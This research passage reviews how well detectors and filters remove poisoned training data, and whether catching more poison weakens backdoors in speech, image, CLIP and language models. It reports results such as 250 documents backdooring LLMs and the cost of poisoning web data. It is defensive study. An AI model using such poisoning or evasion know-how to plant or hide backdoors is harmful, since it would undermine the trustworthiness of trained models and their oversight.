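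Removing most of the poison did not make the model safer. Spectral signatures removed 70% of it, and the attack still succeeded 99.51% of the time, the same rate as after deleting 30% of the data at random. Removing all the poison and nothing else lowered the success rate to 0.25%. Thebaud and colleagues also left fixed numbers of poisoned recordings in the data, and a few dozen were enough to raise the success rate sharply.

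The paper's own filter learns features without using the labels, groups similar recordings into clusters, and discards any recording whose label differs from the most common one in its cluster. A variant discards only the suspicious recordings that have the label under attack. All the poisoned recordings have that label, so both versions miss the same ones. When the attacker used the label "left", both versions missed about 15 poisoned recordings, but attack success was 0.25% with the full filter and 5.15% with the variant. When the attacker used "on", both missed about 11, and attack success was 7.60% with the full filter and 36.03% with the variant.

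The two training sets differ only in that the variant keeps more clean recordings. Extra clean data seems unlikely to strengthen a backdoor, so chance in training may explain much of the gap. When Thebaud and colleagues repeated the filtering ten times, leaving 54 poisoned recordings each time, attack success had a standard deviation of 5.8 points.

The table combines these results with Dey and Islam's. The numbers of remaining poisoned samples are approximate, calculated from the share or number removed.

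| Attack and filter | Poisoned samples left | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, clap to "on", full filter | 11 of 5,407 | 7.6% |
| Speech, clap to "on", one class filtered | 11 of 5,407 | 36.0% |
| Speech, clap to "left", full filter | 15 of 5,407 | 0.25% |
| Speech, clap to "left", one class filtered | 15 of 5,407 | 5.2% |
| Images, truck to deer, SPECTRE | 55 of 1,500 | 1.0% |
| Speech, music to "left", full filter | 75 of 5,407 | 20.8% |
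| Images, truck to deer, neighbour score | 130 of 1,500 | 8.6% |
| Speech, dog bark to "left", full filter | 132 of 5,407 | 22.1% |
| Images, dog to cat, neighbour score | 485 of 1,500 | 53.6% |
| Speech, clap to "left", spectral signatures | 1,610 of 5,407 | 99.5% |

An attack is generally stronger when more poisoned samples survive filtering, but no threshold for the number of survivors or for recall is safe across all attacks. In one case, the filter removed 99.8% of the poison, yet the 11 recordings it missed were enough for a partly working backdoor. In another, SPECTRE removed only 96%, but the 55 images it missed did almost nothing.

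The number of poisoned examples needed can be much larger for other models. *SilentCall* (2026) planted backdoors that made a small language model misuse software tools. In 161 training runs, no backdoor reached 90% attack success with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data. Backdoors became common from about 1,000 examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) also found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. A filter that leaves 500 examples might stop one attack but not another. However, neither experiment involved filtering the data, and the examples a detector misses may not be typical.

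Poisoned samples can also differ in influence. The FLIP attacker scores every label change by how strongly the optimised label favours a wrong class over the correct one, then makes the 1,500 changes with the highest scores. If this score reflects influence, missing the 100 strongest changes does more harm than missing the 100 weakest, but recall is the same in both cases. In the truck-to-deer attack, 291 of the changed labels were not "deer". A detector that finds those well might improve its recall without weakening the backdoor much. This is a guess, because nobody has retrained the model with different groups of these images left in.

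### Controlling the detector directly

An experimenter can also choose how much poison gets through, without running a real detector. Huang, Gong and Reiter (2023), in *Mendata*, did this with a clean-label backdoor attack that poisoned 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. They simulated detectors that selected a trusted subset with a chosen precision and recall, with clean images as the positive class. They drew the clean and poisoned images in each subset at random, so the poison that got through was no harder to detect than the rest.

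They then trained some models on only the trusted subset, and others on the trusted subset plus the remaining images, which Mendata had altered so that their features resembled those of the trusted ones. Without a defence, clean accuracy was 91.9% and attack success was 89.5%. The table shows the results when the trusted subset contained 30% of the clean images, averaged over 20 poisoned datasets.

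| Precision of the trusted subset | Poisoned images in it | Attack success, subset only | Attack success, other images altered and kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.1% | 134 | 5.0% | 31.9% |
| 99.3% | 104 | 5.7% | 21.8% |
| 99.5% | 74 | 4.2% | 19.8% |
| 99.8% | 29 | 2.7% | 5.7% |
| 100% | 0 | 4.3% | 2.6% |

When the defender keeps the altered images, raising precision from 99.1% to 100% cuts attack success from 31.9% to 2.6%. Precision alone does not determine the result, though. A smaller subset with 10% of the clean images also had 99.1% precision, but it contained only 44 poisoned images, and attack success was 7.5%.

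A detector with 99.1% precision is hardly better than choosing at random, because 99% of the whole dataset is clean. Yet training on its subset alone reduced attack success from 89.5% to 5.0%. Almost all of this reduction must come from having less data. Clean accuracy also fell to 76.1%, compared with about 92% when the altered images were included.

A test with a real detector gave a similar result. The attack, which used no trigger, aimed to make the model misclassify one chosen test image. It worked on 17 of 20 poisoned datasets. Huang and colleagues then used a nearest-neighbour method to select images for training, and describe its precision as even lower than a random detector's. But when they trained on only the 3,000 images it selected from each class, the attack worked on just one of the 20 datasets. The poisoned images it let through may have had little influence, or the smaller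 training set may again have weakened the attack.

### Better filtering as part of a repair method

Niu and colleagues also report attack success for the full Progressive Unified Defense and for the simpler method, which filters with the cosine score alone. The table lists these results with the number of poisoned images, out of 500, that each method filtered out.

| Attack | Poisoned images filtered: cosine score alone | Full method | Attack success: cosine score alone | Full method | Repair with clean images |
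|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 455 | 499 | 3.41% | 1.44% | 1.09% |
| Blend | 483 | 500 | 1.15% | 0.55% | 0.93% |
| SIG | 473 | 500 | 3.53% | 0.31% | 1.39% |

Better filtering goes with lower attack success in all three rows, but the methods also differ in other ways. The full method averages the repaired models and makes the model unlearn the flagged images. The last column helps separate these effects, because it shows the basic repair with images known to be clean, where filtering is unnecessary. The full method did better than this against Blend and SIG, so filtering cannot be the only reason for its advantage. (The clean set was half the size of the partly poisoned one, so this comparison isn't exact either.)

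The counts also leave out the clean images each method removed. Differences in set-up may matter too. Mu and colleagues reported 11.3% attack success for the simpler method against the BadNets patch, compared with 3.41% here. That gap is much bigger than the one between the two methods.

These experiments also provide little evidence about retraining from scratch. Niu and colleagues fine-tune a model that already has the backdoor, so the missed images only have to preserve or restore it, not create it as they would have to in a new model.

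### Does catching more poison stop helping?

Dey and Islam argue that beyond some point, catching more poison no longer reduces attack success. An attacker who knows how a detector scores samples can choose poison that the detector ranks as harmless, which can reverse the order of two detectors. In a dog-to-cat attack of this kind, one detector caught 28.4% of the poison and another caught 45.0%. Attack success was 24.2% after removal with the first and 22.2% with the second, too small a difference to confirm with three training runs.

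The same pattern appears across attacks. The trimmed prototype score had an AUPRC of 0.727 on the dog-to-cat attack, 0.786 on cat-to-dog and 0.789 on car-to-truck, but attack success after retraining was between 24.3% and 24.6% on all three.

This evidence does not show that a defender can stop deleting early. A detector that catches 45% of the poison leaves more than half of it in the training data. If a backdoor needs only a few poisoned samples, attack success will barely change until nearly all of them are gone, then fall quickly. In the speech experiments, removing 70% of the poison barely weakened the attack, while removing 99.7% almost eliminated it. If an experiment stops on the flat part of the curve, it can look as though removing more poison would not help.

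Comparing different attacks doesn't answer the question either, because each may need a different number of surviving samples. The three attacks with about 24% attack success might also have different error rates without any poison. Dey and Islam report this rate for the dog-to-cat attack, but not for the other two.

A direct test would be to cut one ranking at several depths and retrain the model after each cut. On dog to cat, the neighbour score catches 67.7% of the poison at a threshold of 0.5 and 95.7% at the threshold from Otsu's method, but Dey and Islam did not train a model at the second threshold. If attack success stayed near 54% there, removing more poison would not have helped. If it fell close to a clean model's 6.1%, the first cut would have been too shallow.

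### Reporting the ranking, the cut and the model together

Controlled evidence of this kind is rare. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that less than 5% of the defences are applied before training. More than 73% were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two small and easy datasets, and researchers almost never tested a defence against an attacker who knew about it. Abad and colleagues also ran over 3,000 experiments, in which the effectiveness of a defence varied substantially with the dataset, model and attack, so one set of retraining results is weak evidence about another.

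*TraceGuard* sensibly reports the filter's recall and false positive rate first, then the attack success and ordinary performance of the model trained on the filtered data. A complete report would connect these results with the number of samples removed and left behind. The neighbour score on truck to deer is an example.

| Part | What to report | Neighbour score, truck to deer |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | AUPRC or average precision, with the number of positives and negatives | 0.614, for 1,500 poisoned and 48,500 clean images |
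| Cut | The rule, and how many poisoned and clean samples it removes | Score above 0.5; about 1,370 poisoned and 1,610 clean |
| Remaining data | The number of poisoned samples left, and of which kinds | About 130; kinds not reported |
| Retrained model | Clean accuracy and attack success over several runs | 91.99% and 8.6% |
| Undefended model | The same two figures | 89.47% and 99.73% |
| Model trained on correct labels | The same two figures | 92.57% and 0.1% |

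A comparison needs a row of counts for each detector. The counts for Confident Learning would show whether it missed more images than the neighbour score or just missed images that were more harmful. The spread between training runs also matters, particularly when two detectors differ by only a few points.

Clean accuracy should be measured only on inputs without the trigger. Thebaud and colleagues measure accuracy on a test set in which a twelfth of the recordings contain the trigger, so their figure rises when a defence stops the attack, even if the model gets no more accurate on the other recordings.

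The experimenter should also delete the same number of samples at random and retrain. Without this control, an almost random detector in Huang and colleagues' experiment would have seemed responsible for reducing attack success from 89.5% to 5.0%.

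## Does ranking work on the text and image-text data used to train large models?

Most of the experiments so far ranked 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. Large models learn from web pages, conversations and captioned images, which have no fixed classes. This rules out scores that compare a sample with the rest of its class, such as spectral signatures. The datasets are also far larger, and attackers may need to poison only a tiny share of them. Some detectors for captioned images still rank most of the poison near the top, although small changes in the test can make them fail, and the results for text are weaker.

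### How few poisoned documents are enough?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard training set had about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter. The researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount of text, and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

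Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack works if the model writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet poisoning it took no more documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's.

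Making a model write gibberish is a limited attack, which the researchers chose because they could measure it without further training. An ordinary text-quality filter could probably spot the random tokens easily, and poison that reads naturally might need more documents. Two other experiments suggest that the pattern is broader, since success in both depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. In one, the trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. In the other, poisoned fine-tuning data made an 8-billion-parameter model comply with harmful requests. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

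### Finding 250 documents among 100 million

Suppose a corpus has 100 million documents and 250 of them are poisoned. The table assumes a detector that catches all 250, so the precisions it lists are the highest possible.

| False positive rate | Clean documents flagged | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 0.025% |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 0.25% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 2.4% |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | 20% |
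| 0.00025% | 250 | 50% |

With 100 million clean documents, even an AUROC of 0.9999 means that 10,000 of them rank above each poisoned document on average. If there were about 250 poisoned documents and the same 10,000 clean documents ranked above all of them, average precision would be about 0.012.

A defender might still find such a ranking useful. Deleting 100,000 documents removes only 0.1% of the corpus, which is a small loss in exchange for removing a backdoor. Inspecting them is much harder, and would take one person about 1,700 hours at one document a minute.

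The defender also needs enough recall to leave too few poisoned documents for the attack to work. In the gibberish experiments, 100 documents were too few, so a filter with a recall of only 60%, which would remove 150 of the 250, might have stopped the attack. But an attacker who can plant 250 documents can probably plant more. With 2,500, the filter would need 96% recall to leave 100. Even then, the attack might work, because the documents the filter missed might be unusually effective.

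### Isolated images in a web dataset

CLIP models learn to give an image and its caption similar features. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* tests detectors on the 2.3 million image-caption pairs that the researchers could still download from CC3M, a web dataset. In the simplest attack, they added a small patch to some images and gave those images captions about bananas. Poisoning 0.01% of the pairs, about 230, was enough for the attack to succeed 100% of the time.

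The researchers first trained CLIP on the poisoned data. It placed images with the trigger in a region of their own, far from clean images. To score an image, they put it in a random batch of 2,048 and measured its distance to its 16th-nearest neighbour. A refined score, the simplified local outlier factor (SLOF), compares this distance with the same distance for each neighbour:

$$\text{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

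Here $d_k(q)$ is the distance from image $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and $N_k(q)$ is the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours. The score is 2 if $q$ is twice as far from its 16th-nearest neighbour as each of its neighbours is from its own 16th-nearest neighbour.

The random batches matter because poisoned images lie close to one another. With 0.01% poison, a batch contains 0.2 poisoned images on average, so the neighbours of a poisoned image are usually all clean and far away. Rare poison can therefore be easier for this score to find. With 10% poison, a batch contains about 200 poisoned images, and SLOF's AUROC for the patch attack fell to 0.63. Raising $k$ to 256 brought it back to 0.9999. (Crowding can't be the whole explanation, because the AUROC was still 0.999 with 5% poison and $k$ at 16.)

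A related score, which estimates how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance, had an AUROC of 0.993 when 0.01% of the data was poisoned but 0.003 when 1% was. At the higher rate, nearly all the poisoned samples were at the opposite end of the ranking, so a defender who didn't know the poisoning rate wouldn't know which end to delete.

The table gives SLOF's results for several attacks. The last column combines the reported false positive rate with the poisoning rate.

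| Attack and image encoder | Poisoning rate | AUROC | False positive rate at 95% recall | Precision at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend, ResNet-50 | 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.03% | 76% |
| WaNet, ResNet-50 | 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.30% | 24% |
| Patch, ResNet-50 | 0.01% | 0.999 | 0.25% | 3.7% |
| Patch on correctly captioned images, ResNet-50 | 0.07% | 0.971 | 11.2% | 0.6% |
| Patch, ViT-B/16 | 0.1% | 0.964 | 22.9% | 0.4% |

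The first three rows have the same AUROC to three decimal places, but their precision ranges from 3.7% to 76%. The last row uses a different type of image encoder, a vision transformer, whose features separated the poison less clearly. The researchers suggest filtering with a ResNet-50 and then training any other model on the remaining data.

Despite the low precision, deletion worked well. The researchers removed the 10% of pairs with the highest scores on a close relative of SLOF and retrained CLIP with a ResNet-50. Attack success fell below 1% for seven of nine attacks. The exceptions were an image-filter trigger, at 9.6%, and a combination of three triggers with different targets, at 15.0%. Clean accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point. For the patch attack, deleting 1% of the pairs was enough, though this still meant deleting about 23,000 pairs to remove at most 230 poisoned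 ones.

Some of the "clean" images near the top of the ranking were not good training data either. Many were placeholders for images that were no longer available. The researchers also found 798 similar pictures of birthday cakes with the same caption. They recovered a cake pattern from their trained model, and adding it to other images made the model match them to that caption 92% of the time. Nobody had deliberately planted this backdoor, so the experiment counted the cake pictures as clean. Because only planted poison counts as a true positive, precision measured on web data may be too low.

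Training loss was a poor score on the same data. ABL, which treats a low loss as suspicious, had an AUROC of 0.28 for the patch attack with a ResNet-50 and between 0.47 and 0.64 for the other attacks. CLIP's loss for a pair depends partly on the other pairs in the training batch, and the researchers suspect this makes the score noisy.

### Agreement between several rankings

The density scores require a CLIP model trained on the suspect data, but *TraceGuard* (September 2026) uses a public CLIP model without further training. It computes six features to detect patterns that many poisoned examples share. If an attacker adds "banana" to the captions of dog photographs, each poisoned caption fits poorly with the captions of the most similar images, which are mostly about dogs. The word also recurs across the poisoned captions, and deleting it makes each one fit better.

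The method combines these features into five rankings and counts how many of them place an example in their top 10%. It then picks one ranking to cut, choosing a share $p$ from 1% to 70% that maximises

$$p\,(c_p - 2)$$

where $c_p$ is the average count above the cut minus the average count below it. The difference must be at least 1. If the top 5% of examples appear in four of the five top tenths on average, $c_p$ is about 3.7 and the result is 0.084. If the average for the top 10% is three, the result is 0.078, so the method prefers the 5% cut. It can then replace this first selection with examples that share an uncommon phrase, or with a smaller group whose feature values stand far above the rest.

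The researchers tested 19 attack configurations on image-text data.

| Filter | Average recall | Average false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| TraceGuard | 98.4% | 5.4% |
| VDC, which checks whether image and text agree | 46.9% | 23.0% |
| CLIPScore, the similarity of image and caption | 36.5% | 4.6% |
| Density detector for CLIP | 7.4% | 3.8% |

TraceGuard's recall was at least 90.0% in all 19 configurations, and its false positive rate was at most 16.2%. After retraining on the filtered data, attack success or a similar measure was 1% or less in 13 of the configurations.

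The last row conflicts with the density detector's own results. In this comparison, the detector caught 4.8% of the poison from a patch attack and flagged 4.95% of the clean examples, which is no better than chance. The comparison used only 100,000 pairs from CC3M, and a model trained on so few might not learn to separate triggered images, but this is a guess.

TraceGuard's own success also depends on the test setup. In the main test of the BadCLIP++ attack, it deleted 5% of 100,000 examples and caught all the poison. Its false positive rate implies that about 300 examples were poisoned, so precision was about 6%. Yet in separate tests at four poisoning rates below 5%, it caught none of the BadCLIP++ poison. The main test's poisoning rate was also well below 5%, so a low rate alone can't explain the failure. Using another CLIP encoder lowered recall from 100% to 1%.

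TraceGuard also missed almost all of the BadCLIP++ poison when the researchers mixed 150 poisoned examples from each of four attacks into 100,000 examples. It caught 0.67% of the BadCLIP++ poison and at least 90% of the poison from each of the other three attacks, for an overall recall of 70% and a precision of about 8%. In a second mixture with less BadCLIP++ poison, it caught none of the BadCLIP++ examples but overall recall rose to 85.5%, so overall recall can be high even when a detector misses an entire attack.

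Removing most of an attack's poison didn't always make the attack less successful. ToxicTextCLIP, which poisons captions, succeeded 93.1% of the time before filtering and 94.0% of the time after TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the poison. In a separate run, removing all the poison lowered the success rate to 1.55%.

On unpoisoned data, TraceGuard deleted 5% to 10% of each single-source dataset and 20% of a mixture of four sources. Within the mixture, it deleted 41% of the examples from CC3M and 6% of those from another source. A defender who ran it on a mixture of datasets could lose much of one of them for no benefit.

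### Poison that reads like ordinary text

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) tests filters on text that users contribute to a fine-tuning dataset. The attacker wants the model to reveal other people's contributions, so the attack doesn't use a hidden trigger. In a poisoned record, the prompt is a request for a question on a topic, such as matrices, and the response is a real mathematics question. The model learns to answer such requests with questions from its training data.

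The researchers mixed 100 poisoned records with 5,040 benign ones, a poisoning rate of about 2%. They tried three detectors of unusual text on the instructions, the responses and both together, and set each to flag 2% of the records. They also asked a language model to judge each record. Five of the ten configurations found no poison at all. The best, a detector called CVDD applied to responses, had a precision of 36.9%, a recall of 38.8% and an F1 of 0.378.

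This is about 19 times the precision of random selection, so the score contains some information about which records are poisoned. But filtering by it would leave roughly 60 poisoned records in the dataset. In another experiment, with just 50 poisoned records, the share of training questions that the attacker could extract almost word for word rose from 2.38% to 8.84%. Furukawa and Oprea don't report retraining after filtering, so the leakage after CVDD is unknown.

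The test also favoured the detectors by using the right share to flag, 2%, which a real defender wouldn't know. But it handicapped them too, because the poisoned instructions follow a repeated template and the researchers removed duplicate texts before scoring. A detector that counted repeated phrases, as TraceGuard does, might have found these instructions, at least until the attacker reworded the requests.

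All these results come from a single cutoff, so they don't show whether a defender who deleted 10% of the dataset would do much better.

### Ranking by influence on a behaviour

Data attribution takes a different approach. It estimates how much each training example contributed to something the model does, then ranks the examples by that estimate. Many methods compare gradients, which describe how training on an example would change the model's parameters. A simple version of the score is

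$$I(z) = \langle g_z, g_{\text{target}}\rangle$$

where $g_z$ is the gradient for training example $z$ and $g_{\text{target}}$ is the gradient for an example of the unwanted behaviour. A high value means that training on $z$ pushes the model towards that behaviour.

Attribution needs an example of the behaviour being traced. A defender can usually supply one for general problems such as toxic answers, but not for a backdoor whose trigger nobody has found. Attribution may therefore be more useful for finding the source of a known problem than for screening new data.

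DABUF, the method in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025), uses unsafe training examples already identified and tries to reduce the noise that builds up when a long answer contributes a gradient for every token. Its developers report that it found jailbreaking examples, which teach a model to ignore its safety rules, better than leading moderation classifiers. They warn that all the unsafe data they injected came from one distribution, while real data would be more varied, and that attackers could manipulate the influence scores to hide their examples.

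*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, also retrains the model after removing the 30 examples that the attribution method LESS ranked as most unsafe. When the unsafe examples were homogeneous, this improved the model's safety more than removing 30 examples chosen by Wildguard, a moderation classifier. The test mainly measures the top of the ranking. Removing 30 documents from a set with 250 poisoned ones would leave at least 220 poisoned documents.

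An estimate of each example's influence may also miss the combined effect of a group of examples. *TraceGuard* compares its six features with gradient-based influence estimates. For the BadCLIP attack, the best correlation was 0.76. For an attack that uses an ordinary word as part of its trigger, the correlations were between −0.05 and 0.26, but deleting the examples that TraceGuard selected still reduced attack success almost as much as deleting all the poison.

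### Which poisoning rates are realistic?

Whether ranking works depends on where the data comes from. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* cites estimates that an attacker could poison 0.01% of a large web dataset for about $10 by buying expired domains that the dataset still links to. Poisoning 0.1% would cost about $10,000. The CC3M tests at poisoning rates of 0.01% to 0.1% are therefore realistic for web data, but rates of 5% or 10% are not.

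Higher rates are plausible for small fine-tuning datasets, where a single user could contribute 100 of 5,140 records, as in Furukawa and Oprea's test. TraceGuard's tests are harder to classify because they use the poison rates from the original attack papers. The number of samples removed implies a rate of about 0.3% for BadCLIP++ but 5% for the attack with an ordinary trigger word. A rate of 0.3% would be expensive for an attacker to reach in web data. An attacker could realistically add 300 poisoned examples, but they would be a much smaller share of a larger dataset.

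Even the 0.01% tests have a poisoning rate 40 times higher than in the case of 250 poisoned documents among 100 million. The lowest false positive rate in the SLOF table is 0.03%, for the Blend attack, where recall is 95%. On those 100 million documents, a text detector with the same rates would flag about 30,000 clean documents and 238 poisoned ones, a precision of about 0.8%.
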